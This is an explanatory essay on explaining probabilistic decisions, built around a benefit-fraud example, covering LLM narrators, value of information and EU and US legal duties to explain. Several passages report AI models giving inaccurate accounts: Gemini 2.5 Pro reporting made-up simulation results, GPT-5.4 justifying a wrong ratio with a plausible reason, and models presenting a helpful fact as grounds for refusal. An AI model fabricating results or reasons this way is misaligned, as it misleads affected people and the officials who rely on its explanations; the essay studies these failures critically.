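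Three modellers and one breadmaking expert tried successive versions of the assistant. Two of the four found it somewhat useful for keeping track of their tests, but the modellers thought its answers were too long. "I kind of can't be bothered to read so many words", one participant said. The assistant was weakest on questions about bread, and the quality of its answers depended on details such as whether the variables had English or French names.

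One of its answers shows how a narrator can claim more than a calculation supports. A statistical test had found that the bread's colour and thickness were still related after taking crispiness into account. The assistant reported this correctly, then warned that changing the colour might unintentionally change the thickness. The test could not show that, since colour and thickness might both depend on something else, such as the oven. The study had four participants and did not test what they understood, so it is useful mainly as a list of things that can go wrong.

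### GPT-5.4 and four legal networks

Keppens (2026), in *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*, examined how much calculation a language model can safely do for itself. He asked GPT-5.4 to explain likelihood ratios from four small networks about legal evidence, under three conditions:

1. GPT-5.4 received only the network, with its probability tables and any earlier observations.
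2. It also received the exact likelihood ratio and the exact probabilities of the variables under each hypothesis.
3. It also received some of the messages from belief propagation, an algorithm that calculates probabilities by passing messages along the network's connections. Each message shows how strongly one part of the network supports each value of a variable.

In the first condition, he ran each calculation 100 times.

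| Network | Variables | Correct ratio | Answers from GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace left on a victim | 4 | 37.06 | Correct apart from small rounding errors |
| Flammable traces after a fire | 8 | 1.006 | Correct apart from small rounding errors |
| Traces on both victim and suspect | 14 | 18.07 | About 390 in nearly half the runs |
| Previous conviction after an acquittal | 5 | 0.66 | About 1.21 in 4 runs |

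In the third network, investigators find a trace on the suspect that matches the victim, then one on the victim that matches the suspect. The first trace makes it likely that the two had some contact, even if the suspect is innocent, so the second is less incriminating than it would be alone. The second trace's likelihood ratio is 390 without the first trace and 18 with it. GPT-5.4 often calculated 390 and presented it as the answer to the full question. In a typical case, it wrongly added that the first trace made no difference once guilt or innocence was known. A reader who checked whether the explanation mentioned the first trace would have found that it did, and that it gave a plausible reason for ignoring it.

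The four errors in the jury network were rarer, but they reversed the conclusion, so that the previous conviction appeared to support guilt. Most people expect that, so they would be unlikely to question the wrong answer. Keppens could not find the cause.

If a narrator made the same kind of mistake in the benefit claim and ignored the overlap between the address and the bank account, it would report a 32 percent probability of fraud instead of 19.1 percent. Its explanation would then wrongly justify holding the claim to the claimant, when the office should have paid it.

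Supplying the exact values, with an instruction not to recalculate them, removed the errors from all the runs. The explanations also became a quarter to a half shorter. When Keppens deliberately misread a ratio of 18 as meaning that the suspect was 18 times more likely to be guilty, GPT-5.4 corrected the mistake.

Exact values did not always produce a good explanation. For the jury network, GPT-5.4 reported only that, after an acquittal, a guilty defendant was less likely than an innocent one to have a previous conviction. This is true but explains little. When given the belief-propagation messages, it often identified explaining away as the real reason without being prompted. Without the messages, it gave much the same reason only after Keppens objected that the result was counterintuitive.

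The messages are only approximate when a network has loops. Before any evidence is considered, the messages in the smallest network imply a 0.4 percent probability that a trace passed to the victim, while the exact figure is 1.0 percent. They can still show which influences conflict, but an explanation should take its numbers from the exact calculation.

The study was qualitative, used one language model and did not test the explanations on readers. The perfect score in the second condition shows that GPT-5.4 reliably copied a number it had been given, but not that the reasons it gave with the number were right. Keppens judged the reasons from selected examples and did not score repeated explanations for consistency. Even for the numbers, 100 correct results in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent.

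### Newer evidence on the arithmetic

Language models are getting better at such calculations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave several models all the probabilities they needed to work out which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to. Models that had to answer immediately did badly. They often picked the right class but gave it far too much or too little probability. Newer models such as Gemma 4 gave almost exact answers when they could reason first.

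A harder version required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this but had no way to run a simulation, and it reported made-up results. When it could write and run code, its answers were close to the correct probabilities.

This doesn't settle whether newer models would still make the mistakes that Keppens found. Filbry and colleagues did not use his networks or any OpenAI model. In their task, the results of different experiments were independent once the class was known, so a model could just multiply the probabilities. GPT-5.4 failed where an earlier observation changed the value of later evidence, even though it was free to reason at length. Access to code would probably prevent many such errors, but somebody would have to check that the language model's program represented the office's network correctly. The office already has software that calculates the answer, so it has little reason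 to take that risk.

### Calculate first, narrate afterwards

The sensible rule is to calculate every number with the network and use the language model only to describe the results. This prevents most numerical errors, but the language model can still misstate the reasons for a decision.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested several language models on exact SHAP values for adverse decisions, including refusals of credit. The models nearly always stated the probability correctly. They were less reliable about whether each fact had counted for or against the person, and 86 percent of those errors presented a fact that had helped the person as a reason for the adverse decision. Some of the misreported facts sounded bad but had counted in the applicant's favour, such as having no checking account. In other cases, the model misstated a fact's effect in a way that justified the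 outcome. Some groups more often have facts that the models misreport, so they also receive more of the wrong explanations.

The claimant would then read that her employer's record was a reason for holding her claim, when it was the only finding that helped her. This error cannot occur with a template that sorts findings by likelihood ratio.

Language models give more complete explanations when their input is more structured. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), which concerns optimisation problems rather than Bayesian networks, GPT-4o covered 84 percent of the relevant reasons when it received a computed graph of them, and 64 percent when it received only a set of conflicting constraints. On a second problem, the figures were 85 and 69 percent. With fewer than five reasons, it could give complete explanations without the graph, so the three findings in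 the benefit claim should be few enough to explain completely without one.

An office can also check the text before sending it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a second language model to extract the rank, direction and value of each fact from the finished text, and compares them with the original table. This should catch the error about the employer's record, but not an invented reason attached to a correct number, like the assistant's warning about bread colour. The second model may also misread the text.

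Wording is harder to control. A claimant who asks the same question twice may get answers that differ in emphasis, and two claimants with identical findings may get different letters. When Filbry and colleagues asked language models for the probabilities of related events in separate conversations, the answers contradicted one another in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and test. Within a single conversation, the better models were mostly consistent. Supplying the model with the numbers keeps those numbers consistent, but anything the model adds may still vary. The office would therefore need to keep a copy of every text it sends, since it could not count on reproducing one for an appeal.

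For these reasons, the decision letter should probably come from a template, with a language model available for questions. Some questions need a new calculation, because the language model could only guess the answers from the letter. If the claimant asks whether a tenancy agreement would help, the language model should enter the move into the network and report that the probability of fraud would fall to 5 percent.

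## From belief to decision and the value of missing information

The template letter in the previous section includes the office's 20 percent threshold but gives no reason for it. A claimant could accept every step that leads to 32 percent and still object that, since her claim is probably honest, the office ought to pay it. The calculation of the belief cannot answer her. The answer depends on what the office's mistakes cost, which is 2,000 euros for paying a fraudulent claim and 500 for holding an honest one:

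expected loss of paying = 9/28 × 2,000 = 643 euros

expected loss of holding = 19/28 × 500 = 339 euros

Holding has the lower expected loss, even though it will be a mistake about two times in three. Paying and holding are equally costly at the probability p where 2,000p equals 500(1 − p), which gives the threshold:

threshold = 500 / (500 + 2,000) = 20 percent

*Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) describes the same rule in medicine. The treatment threshold is the probability of disease at which a clinician is indifferent between treating and not treating. Above that threshold, the clinician treats the patient as if the disease were certain. Similarly, a hold at 32 percent feels no different to a claimant from a hold at 95 percent unless the office tells her the probability.

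The threshold depends only on the losses, so changing them can reverse the decision while the belief stays the same:

| Cost of holding an honest claim | Threshold | Decision at 32 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 4.8% | Hold |
| 500 euros | 20% | Hold |
| 1,500 euros | 43% | Pay |

In the first row, the threshold is below the 5 percent prior, so the office would hold a claim before checking any facts about it.

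### Whose losses count

Paying a fraudulent claim costs the public 2,000 euros. Most of the 500 euros falls on the claimant, but the office chooses both figures.

In *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) argue that the losses in PATHFINDER, the program for pathologists, should reflect the patient's preferences, because a pathologist only provides information. Suppose a patient has a 90 percent chance of mononucleosis and a 10 percent chance of Hodgkin's disease. Treatment for Hodgkin's is highly invasive, but delaying it lowers the chance of survival, and patients may differ greatly over which risk they would take. Questioning every patient would have been slow and expensive, so the program used the preferences of its main expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani.

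The argument only partly carries over to benefits. Nearly every claimant, honest or not, would rather have the money now, so a threshold based on claimants' preferences alone would be close to 100 percent. The office has to weigh their losses against the public's, which is a political judgement. It could still take more account of each claimant's circumstances. A month's delay may do little harm to someone with savings but cause someone else to lose her home, yet the office values the harm at 500 euros in both cases.

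Many organisations never write the losses down. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, note that threshold decisions are common because nobody has to state any utilities, which are losses with the sign reversed. But a threshold still implies a judgement about losses, whatever the reason for choosing it. If the probabilities are calibrated, a 20 percent threshold implies that paying one fraudulent claim is as bad as holding four honest ones. Likewise, Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 would imply that an unnecessary investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case, although its scores were probably too poorly calibrated for that conclusion to hold. Rotterdam investigated the top 10 percent, so whether it investigated someone also depended on other people's scores.

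An explanation of the decision should therefore include the two losses, or at least their ratio. A claimant who does not understand Bayes' rule can still disagree that one fraud is as bad as four wrongful holds.

### What a missing fact is worth

The office can ask for more information before deciding whether to pay or hold. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* showed how to calculate what that information is worth. In his example, a construction company is bidding for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder, and it wants to know how much it should pay to learn the lowest rival bid.

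The expected value of information is how much the expected loss would fall, on average, if the decision-maker learned a missing fact before acting. With perfect information, the office would learn for certain whether the claim was fraudulent:

value of perfect information = lowest expected loss now − average loss if the truth is known first

An office that knew the truth about every claim would make no mistakes, so its average loss would be zero. Perfect information about this claim is therefore worth the whole 339.29 euros, and no document can be worth more.

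Real documents are imperfect evidence, since some honest people lack them and some dishonest people can get them. Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, give a formula for engineering measurements that also works here. With a for an action, L(a) for its loss and y for a possible answer, it becomes:

value of asking = min over a of E[L(a)] − sum over y of P(y) × min over a of E[L(a) | y]

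The office works out the best action for each possible answer, averages the resulting losses and subtracts that average from the loss it expects now. The difference is the value of the information, which can never be negative because the office can ignore the answer. Friedli and colleagues then subtract the cost of the measurement to get its net value.

Suppose the office could ask for a letter from the claimant's landlord confirming that she lives at the address on her form. The office estimates that 90 percent of honest claimants and 30 percent of fraudulent ones could produce one, regardless of the other findings.

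| Answer | Probability of this answer | Probability of fraud | Best action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 70.7% | 13.6% | Pay | 272.73 euros |
| No letter | 29.3% | 76.8% | Hold | 115.85 euros |

The average loss after asking is 0.707 × 272.73 + 0.293 × 115.85, or 226.79 euros. That is 112.50 less than 339.29, so the letter is worth 112.50 euros before costs.

This value comes from paying honest claims that the office would otherwise hold. Among 2,240 claims with the same three findings, 1,520 are honest and 720 are fraudulent. If the office does not ask, it holds them all. If it asks, it can pay 1,368 of the honest claims, but it also pays 216 fraudulent ones. It still holds the other 152 honest claims and 504 fraudulent ones. The money saved on honest claims exceeds the money lost to fraud by 252,000 euros, or 112.50 euros for each of the 2,240 claims.

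### A payslip that changes nothing

The office could instead ask for a payslip, which it thinks 95 percent of honest claimants and 85 percent of fraudulent ones could produce. With a payslip, the probability of fraud would be 29.8 percent, and without one it would be 58.7 percent. Both probabilities are above the threshold, so the office would hold the claim either way. Its expected loss would stay at 339.29 euros, so the payslip would have no value for this decision.

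This is possible even though a missing payslip triples the odds of fraud, just as the new bank account did, because evidence can change a belief without changing what anyone does. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, make this point about choosing among three Swiss sites for nuclear waste. Some geological uncertainties may greatly affect the probability that erosion will expose the waste, yet have no effect on which site is best. Almost anything might be relevant to a model, so Henrion and colleagues similarly recommend deciding whether to include a detail by asking if it is likely to change the recommended decision.

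The weights of evidence make this test quick to apply. The claim is 2.8 decibans above the threshold. A payslip would lower it by only 0.5, too little to release the payment, but the landlord's letter would lower it by 4.8, which is enough.

When asking for more information is an option, there are two thresholds instead of one. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* describes them for a doctor, who withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one and orders a test in between. If asking for the landlord's letter costs 20 euros in total, the benefit office should pay without asking when the probability of fraud is below 4.8 percent, and hold without asking when it is above 41 percent. At 32 percent, it should ask for the letter, an option that an office choosing only between paying and holding would miss.

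### Telling the claimant what to send

Straub and colleagues like the value of information partly because it translates into plain statements such as "Eliminating the uncertainty in factor A has an expected value of 5000 Euro". An engineer can use that sentence to plan a survey, but a claimant told that her landlord's letter has an expected value of 112.50 euros might reasonably take the figure as the price the office would pay for it.

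The 112.50 euros is an average over claimants who have the letter and claimants who don't. The office needs this figure to decide what to ask for, but the claimant probably knows whether she can get the letter. She needs to know what will happen in each case:

> We are holding your payment because your address does not match the register and your bank account is new. Please send us a letter from your landlord confirming that you live at the address on your form. If you send it, our estimate of the chance of fraud will fall from 32 to 14 percent and we will pay your claim. If you do not, the estimate will rise to 77 percent and we will investigate. If you have no landlord, please tell us. You do not need to send a payslip, because it would not change our decision.

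The sentence about the payslip saves her from looking for a document that cannot help. Without that sentence, an anxious claimant might send everything she has, and somebody would have to read it all.

The letter leaves out the expected losses of 339 and 643 euros. Henrion and colleagues warn that giving people the expected utility of each option and telling them to choose the highest is unlikely to persuade them. People need to understand why one option is better and which assumptions matter most. A sentence about the office's priorities would probably explain the decision to the claimant better than the two totals: "We treat paying one fraudulent claim as being as serious as delaying four honest ones."

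### Programs that recommend the next test

Doctors have had this kind of help for decades. After a pathologist enters what she has seen in a lymph node, PATHFINDER can suggest which features to check next. According to *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, the program computes the value of perfect information for every feature she has not yet reported and displays the highest-scoring ones.

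The program also explains its suggestion. In an example from Heckerman and colleagues, the two leading diagnoses are an early phase of AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia, and the program recommends checking for monocytoid cells. Its bar chart shows that hyperplasia becomes slightly more likely relative to AIDS if the cells are absent, and much less likely if they are present or prominent. A fourth result, confluence, would make no difference. The display also gives the cost of checking, which is negligible here. The pathologist can therefore see why the question is worth answering before she answers it, although the chart does not show how the patient's treatment would change.

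Heckerman and colleagues report that PATHFINDER's diagnoses were sensitive to patients' preferences but its suggestions about what to observe were not. They therefore let the program recommend only observations and considered one person's preferences good enough for that purpose. A benefit office cannot do the same, because its preferences also affect which information is worth seeking. If holding an honest claim cost 1,500 euros, the office would pay at 32 percent, and a missing payslip would then be a reason to hold. The payslip would be worth 46 euros instead of nothing.

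*BANTER* (Haddawy, Jacobson and Kahn, 1997) describes a teaching program that uses a simpler rule. In one example, a 41-year-old woman has abdominal pain, and her history and examination raise the probability of gallstones from 12.8 to 22.7 percent. To confirm gallstones, the program recommends a CT scan, because a positive result would raise the probability to 98.7 percent. To rule them out, it recommends ultrasound, because a negative result would lower the probability to 1.6 percent. It then lists the other tests in order and explains how each one is connected to the diagnosis. For example, gallstones inflame the gallbladder, and a third test detects the inflammation.

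A student can follow this easily, but the rule uses only the most favourable result of each test. It doesn't account for how likely that result is, what the test costs or whether anyone would act differently. For example, there might be a document that 1 percent of honest claimants and no fraudulent ones could produce. Producing it would reduce the probability of fraud to zero, so BANTER's rule would rank it above the landlord's letter for ruling out fraud. But it would be worth only 3.39 euros, because almost nobody has it.

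An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two more kinds of box, one for decisions and one for losses. The benefit office would add a box for "pay or hold" and a box for the loss, which depends on both the decision and whether there was fraud. Arrows into the decision box show what the office will know when it decides. The value of the landlord's letter is how much the expected loss falls when the office adds an arrow from "landlord's letter" to the decision box and recalculates. Because the diagram shows the losses alongside the evidence, readers are less likely to overlook them. Elvira, a research program from Spain, generates explanations for both influence diagrams and Bayesian networks.

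### How likely the decision is to change

Derks and de Waal count a different measure, the same-decision probability, among explanations of decisions. It is the probability that the decision-maker would make the same decision after learning certain facts that are still unknown. Chen and colleagues define it for a decision d that requires a probability of at least T, given the evidence e and the unknown facts h:

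same-decision probability = sum of P(h | e) over all h for which P(d | e, h) ≥ T

The same-decision probability is 100 percent for the payslip but only 29 percent for the landlord's letter, because there is a 29 percent chance that the claimant cannot produce the letter. The office should not defend the hold very firmly, since requesting the letter would lead it to reverse the hold 71 percent of the time.

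A probability well above the threshold does not guarantee a stable decision. The stability of a decision depends more on whether missing information could change it than on the probability's distance from the threshold. Chen and colleagues give two cases in which sensors suggest an intrusion and the threshold is 50 percent. In one, the probability of an intrusion is 77.5 percent, but there is a 22 percent chance that reading the remaining sensors would reverse the decision. In the other, the probability is only 59.9 percent, but no reading of the remaining sensors could reverse the decision.

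The same-decision probability is easy to misapply. Derks and de Waal imagine a doctor who concludes that a patient smokes if the probability exceeds 55 percent. Learning that the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer raises the probability from 50 to 84 percent, but he may have hidden a recent trip to Asia, where tuberculosis is more common. They report a same-decision probability of 84 percent, which seems too low if the trip is the only thing unknown. With the usual tables for this textbook network, the probability that he smokes is 71 percent if he made the trip and 85 percent if he did not. Both are above 55 percent, so the doctor would reach the same conclusion either way, and the same-decision probability should be 100 percent.

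Calculating the measure exactly can take a long time because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unknown facts. Chen and colleagues' algorithm adds up weights of evidence and skips all combinations of the remaining facts when those facts could not move the log odds across the threshold. On a network with 30 unknown facts and 1.6 billion combinations, it finished in 16 seconds, while checking every combination exceeded the 20-minute limit.

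The same-decision probability does not show how much changing the decision would matter. In the version of the network that includes moving house, the probability of fraud is 19.1 percent and the office would pay. Finding out whether the claimant had moved would change that decision only 23 percent of the time but would be worth 266 euros, more than twice the value of the landlord's letter in the simpler model. If she had not moved, the probability of fraud would rise to 65 percent, and holding the claim would avoid a large expected loss. An office that asked only about facts likely to change its decision could fail to ask questions like this one.

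The measure also depends on the threshold. *Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) studies this dependence in detail. If the office raised its threshold from 20 to 43 percent, it would pay the claim, and the same-decision probability for the letter would rise from 29 to 71 percent. If it lowered the threshold to 10 percent, it would hold the claim with or without the letter, and the probability would be 100 percent. An office could therefore make its decisions look more robust by choosing an extreme threshold.

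### What would have led to a different decision

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which different facts would have led to a different decision. For this claim, the office could give two:

- If your address had matched the register, the probability of fraud would have been 3.4 percent and we would have paid.
- If your bank account had not been new, it would have been 7.3 percent and we would have paid.

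Counterfactuals have attracted lawyers because they are short, require no knowledge of probability, and let an organisation keep most of its model private. However, they do not show why the facts affected the decision as they did. *Persuasive contrastive explanations for Bayesian networks* (Koopman and Renooij, 2021) therefore proposes combining counterfactuals with reasons that support the actual outcome.

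A counterfactual changes a fact the office already has, while the value of information concerns a fact it does not yet have. The office knows that the addresses differ, so "if they had matched" describes a different claim. It does not know whether the claimant can produce a landlord's letter, so "if you send one" describes something that may still happen to this claim. A claimant whose facts are all correct may learn little from the counterfactuals, but she can act on a request for the letter.

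People often read a counterfactual as advice. Recourse is a change that the affected person can make to get a different decision. Her options depend on whether the change is to a record or to the world. If the register is out of date because of a clerk's error, correcting it makes the office's evidence more accurate, and the new calculation should replace the old one. But she can make her bank account older only by waiting, and opening another would just give her a second new account.

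The figure of 3.4 percent describes people whose addresses matched without prompting, not claimants who update the register after receiving the letter. Suppose that, once the office has pointed out the mismatch, 90 percent of honest claimants and 60 percent of fraudulent ones update the register. An update would then multiply the odds of fraud by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and lower the probability from 32 to 24 percent. The office would still hold the claim, so a claimant who followed its first counterfactual as advice would not be paid, even though the counterfactual was true.

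For the same reason, an office that tells people how to get a different decision should estimate how they will respond. This applies to the landlord's letter too. The share of fraudulent claimants who can produce one might rise from 30 to 50 percent once everyone knows that the office asks for it. The probability of fraud given a letter would then be 20.8 percent, just above the threshold, and the office could no longer justify its promise to pay.

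### Where the value of information misleads

The office can calculate the value of a fact only if its model includes that fact. The original model has three findings and no variable for moving house, so the office can use it to calculate the value of a landlord's letter, but not to discover that asking "Have you recently moved?" would be more worthwhile. Claimants have no reason to think a recent move is relevant unless somebody asks about it.

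Even for facts in the model, the value of 112.50 euros is uncertain. Iskandar (2026) warns in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that a value calculated from a single set of probabilities can look more precise than the evidence allows, and recommends also reporting the lowest and highest values across all the probabilities the evidence supports. If the prior could be anything from 2 to 10 percent, the landlord's letter could be worth from nothing to 240 euros. The maximum occurs at a prior of 2.7 percent, where the office is undecided between paying and holding, so checking only the two ends of the range would miss it.

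The estimates may also be wrong for some groups. The claimant lives with her sister and may have no landlord of her own. If only half of honest people in her situation could get such a letter, compared with 30 percent of fraudulent ones, not having one would raise her probability of fraud to 40 percent, not 77. Having one would lower it to 22 percent, which is still above the threshold. The letter has no value in cases like hers because it wouldn't change the decision, so the office should ask for something else.

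If the office does not disclose its losses, the claimant also cannot tell whether a request might help her. At a threshold of 20 percent, the landlord's letter can only help, since the office would hold the claim without it. At 43 percent, the office would pay without asking for the letter, so the only change a request could make is to cause a hold. Among 1,520 honest claimants, 152 would then have their payments stopped because they could not produce the letter, even though a free request never raises the office's own expected loss.

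Most questions burden the person who has to answer them. She may have to take time off work, pay for copies or ask a favour of a landlord she is already in dispute with. These burdens add up, but they do not appear in the office's accounts. The landlord's letter would be worth 22.50 euros for a claimant about whom the office knows nothing and whose probability of fraud is 5 percent. An office that counted 20 euros for its own time would therefore ask every such claimant for a letter. If it also counted 10 euros for the claimant's time, it would not ask any of them.

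The office cannot simply add the values of separate requests either. The payslip is worth nothing alone, but suppose the office already had the landlord's letter and the two were independent given whether there was fraud. A missing payslip would then raise the probability from 13.6 percent back to 32 percent, and the office would hold the claim after all. Together, the two requests are worth 126.16 euros, 13.66 more than the letter alone. By contrast, two documents that show the same thing, such as a tenancy agreement and a landlord's letter, might each be valuable alone, but once the office has one, the other adds little.

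Chen and colleagues describe the usual method, which values one observation at a time, as greedy and short-sighted. Valuing every combination of observations is more accurate but takes much longer to compute. It could also harm the claimant if the office used it to justify one request after another. Her letter promises payment if she sends one document. If the office then asks for the payslip, it breaks that promise, even though it may gain a few euros on average.

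### No test on the people who get the request

No test on affected people supports the letter proposed above. PATHFINDER's explanations were for pathologists and BANTER's were for students, while Chen and colleagues measured their algorithm's speed. None of this is evidence that a claimant would understand the letter or be more likely to send the right document.

The closest evidence comes from Nyberg and colleagues, who found that explanations did not measurably help people reason about facts the explanations omitted. This is a reason to state what will follow from each answer.

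An office that already writes to thousands of claimants could test this fairly cheaply by randomly sending some of them its usual letter and others a letter that states what to send, why and what will happen. It would then compare how many honest claimants sent the right document, how many sent unnecessary ones and how long they waited for their money. It would also have to investigate a random sample of the paid claims, because a clearer letter might help fraudulent claimants as much as honest ones.

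## What must be told to the affected person and what may be withheld

The letter proposed in the previous section would tell the claimant the office's estimate, the facts behind it and what would change the decision. An office might prefer to tell her less. The information she can insist on depends mostly on where she lives and on how far software, rather than a person, made the decision.

In the European Union, an affected person's main right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information without being asked when it obtains their data.

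These duties apply to the decisions covered by Article 22. These are decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously. Article 22 forbids them unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A benefit office would normally rely on a law, which must contain its own safeguards for claimants.

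### When a score counts as a decision

In the example, software compares 32 percent with a threshold of 20 percent and stops the payment. That is very likely an automated decision under Article 22, since going without benefits is serious even if the money arrives later. Whether Article 22 applies is less obvious when one organisation calculates a probability and another acts on it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and passes the result to lenders. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that nobody disputed that the process was automated or that being refused a loan is serious, so the Court had to decide whether a score can itself be a decision. It held that a score can be, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case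 CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if Article 22 did not cover the agency.

A caseworker in the benefit office may see the 32 percent and click "hold", but if caseworkers hold nearly every claim above the threshold, the office cannot safely argue that a human decided. This is an inference from the SCHUFA ruling, which involved two separate organisations rather than software and staff in one office. The Court did not say how often people must follow a score before the decision counts as automated. To assess its own position, an office could start by counting how often its caseworkers pay claims that the system would hold.

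### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The main ruling on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score indicating that her credit was very good.

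In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had not properly explained the assessment or adequately justified its failure to do so. When CK tried to enforce the decision, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to list what the company had to provide. The list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the explanation was accurate.

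The CJEU set a different standard, under which the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must meet this standard even if its model is complex. The Court added that, for a credit profile, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

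The words "actually applied" nearly require a faithful explanation. A method such as LIME, which only approximates a model's behaviour, might not meet this standard if it identified the wrong facts. The Court did not discuss such methods.

### The benefit letter under the GDPR

A letter containing only the 32 percent would not be enough, because it would give the result without the procedure. (The claimant can probably obtain the figure anyway, since a score about her is personal data.) Sending her all seven numbers and Bayes' rule would also be inadequate, because few claimants could use that description of the calculation, even though it would be complete.

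The balance sheet does better because it shows which facts the office used and which way each one counted. A version in decibans would probably not meet the plain-language requirement, but the template letter probably would, since it gives the same facts in words and percentages.

The ruling does not mention thresholds, but if the office withheld its threshold, the claimant would read that her claim is probably honest and not know why the office is keeping her money. Under the official guidelines that the CJEU cites, the affected person should be told the reasoning behind a decision or the criteria for it, and a threshold is clearly a criterion. It is less certain that the office must also disclose the 2,000 and 500 euros from which it derived the threshold.

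Counterfactuals fit the Court's suggestion about different data, but the two in the previous section omit the employer record, which the office also used. The office could add, "If your employer's record had not matched, our estimate would have been 74 percent." The decision would have been the same, but the claimant would learn that the record helped her.

### The AI Act and decisions with a human in them

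An office that leaves the final decision to a caseworker may fall outside Article 22. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers some of these cases, since it does not require full automation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, so it probably covers the office's system, if such a small network counts as AI.

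The claimant could then demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. No version of the letter so far describes that role, so the office would have to add, for example, that the software recommended a hold and a caseworker confirmed it after reading the file.

It is harder to say when she can use this right. Article 86 was due to apply, with most of the Act, from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for those listed in Annex III. The regulation did not change or postpone Article 86, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the remaining provisions still began to apply on 2 August.

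The right therefore already exists on paper. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed, so an office could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in service before that date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A claimant whose office installed its system in 2025 might therefore have to wait until 2030. Until a court settles these points, the GDPR, which the new regulation leaves unchanged, is the safer basis for a request.

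### Reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, federal law sets detailed rules for the reasons lenders must give when they refuse credit. Suppose a lender uses the benefit office's model to screen loan applications for fraud and refuses any with an estimated fraud probability above 20 percent.

The duty is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *§ 1002.9 Notifications* generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must either state its specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, so "your fraud estimate was 32 percent and our limit is 20" would be unlawful as the only reason.

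The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Our lender could therefore write only "address" and "age of bank account". The applicant would not learn that the address counted for more, or that her employer's record had helped her.

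The commentary accepts several methods of choosing the reasons. One is to choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. Most addresses match, so the average applicant gains 2.1 decibans from the address check. This applicant loses 7.8, which puts her 9.9 below average. She is 6.1 below average on the bank account and 1.7 above on the employer record, so this method gives the same two reasons as the balance sheet. In other models, it could give a fact that helped the applicant as a reason, if that fact helped the average applicant more.

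Under Regulation B, if an application lacks information that the applicant could supply, the lender may send a notice that lists the missing information, sets a deadline, and states that the lender will stop considering the application if the information isn't provided by then. The lender cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason for a refusal if it already had enough data to decide.

The CFPB has withdrawn two circulars that gave lenders additional guidance on complex models. Circular 2023-03 (CFPB, 2024) told lenders that they could not pick reasons from the checklist on the bureau's sample form if those reasons were inaccurate or too vague, and a 2022 circular dealt with complex algorithms. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the bureau did not question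 the content of any of them in its withdrawal notice.

Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau issued a new circular on 5 May 2026 that again holds lenders responsible for explaining models they find hard to interpret. This report comes from a trade column, not the bureau, so it needs confirmation. Either way, the regulation still requires every lender to give accurate and specific reasons, whatever model it uses.

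Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026. They keep the duty to give reasons but remove the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its results. The CFPB had earlier described the notices that give these reasons as a tool for identifying discrimination. An applicant who learns that a neutral-looking factor excludes many people like her now has a weaker argument under Regulation B.

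Some states are going further. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. In the example, the data would include the employer record.

The table gives a reading of how each part of the explanation would fare if the office or lender sent nothing else.

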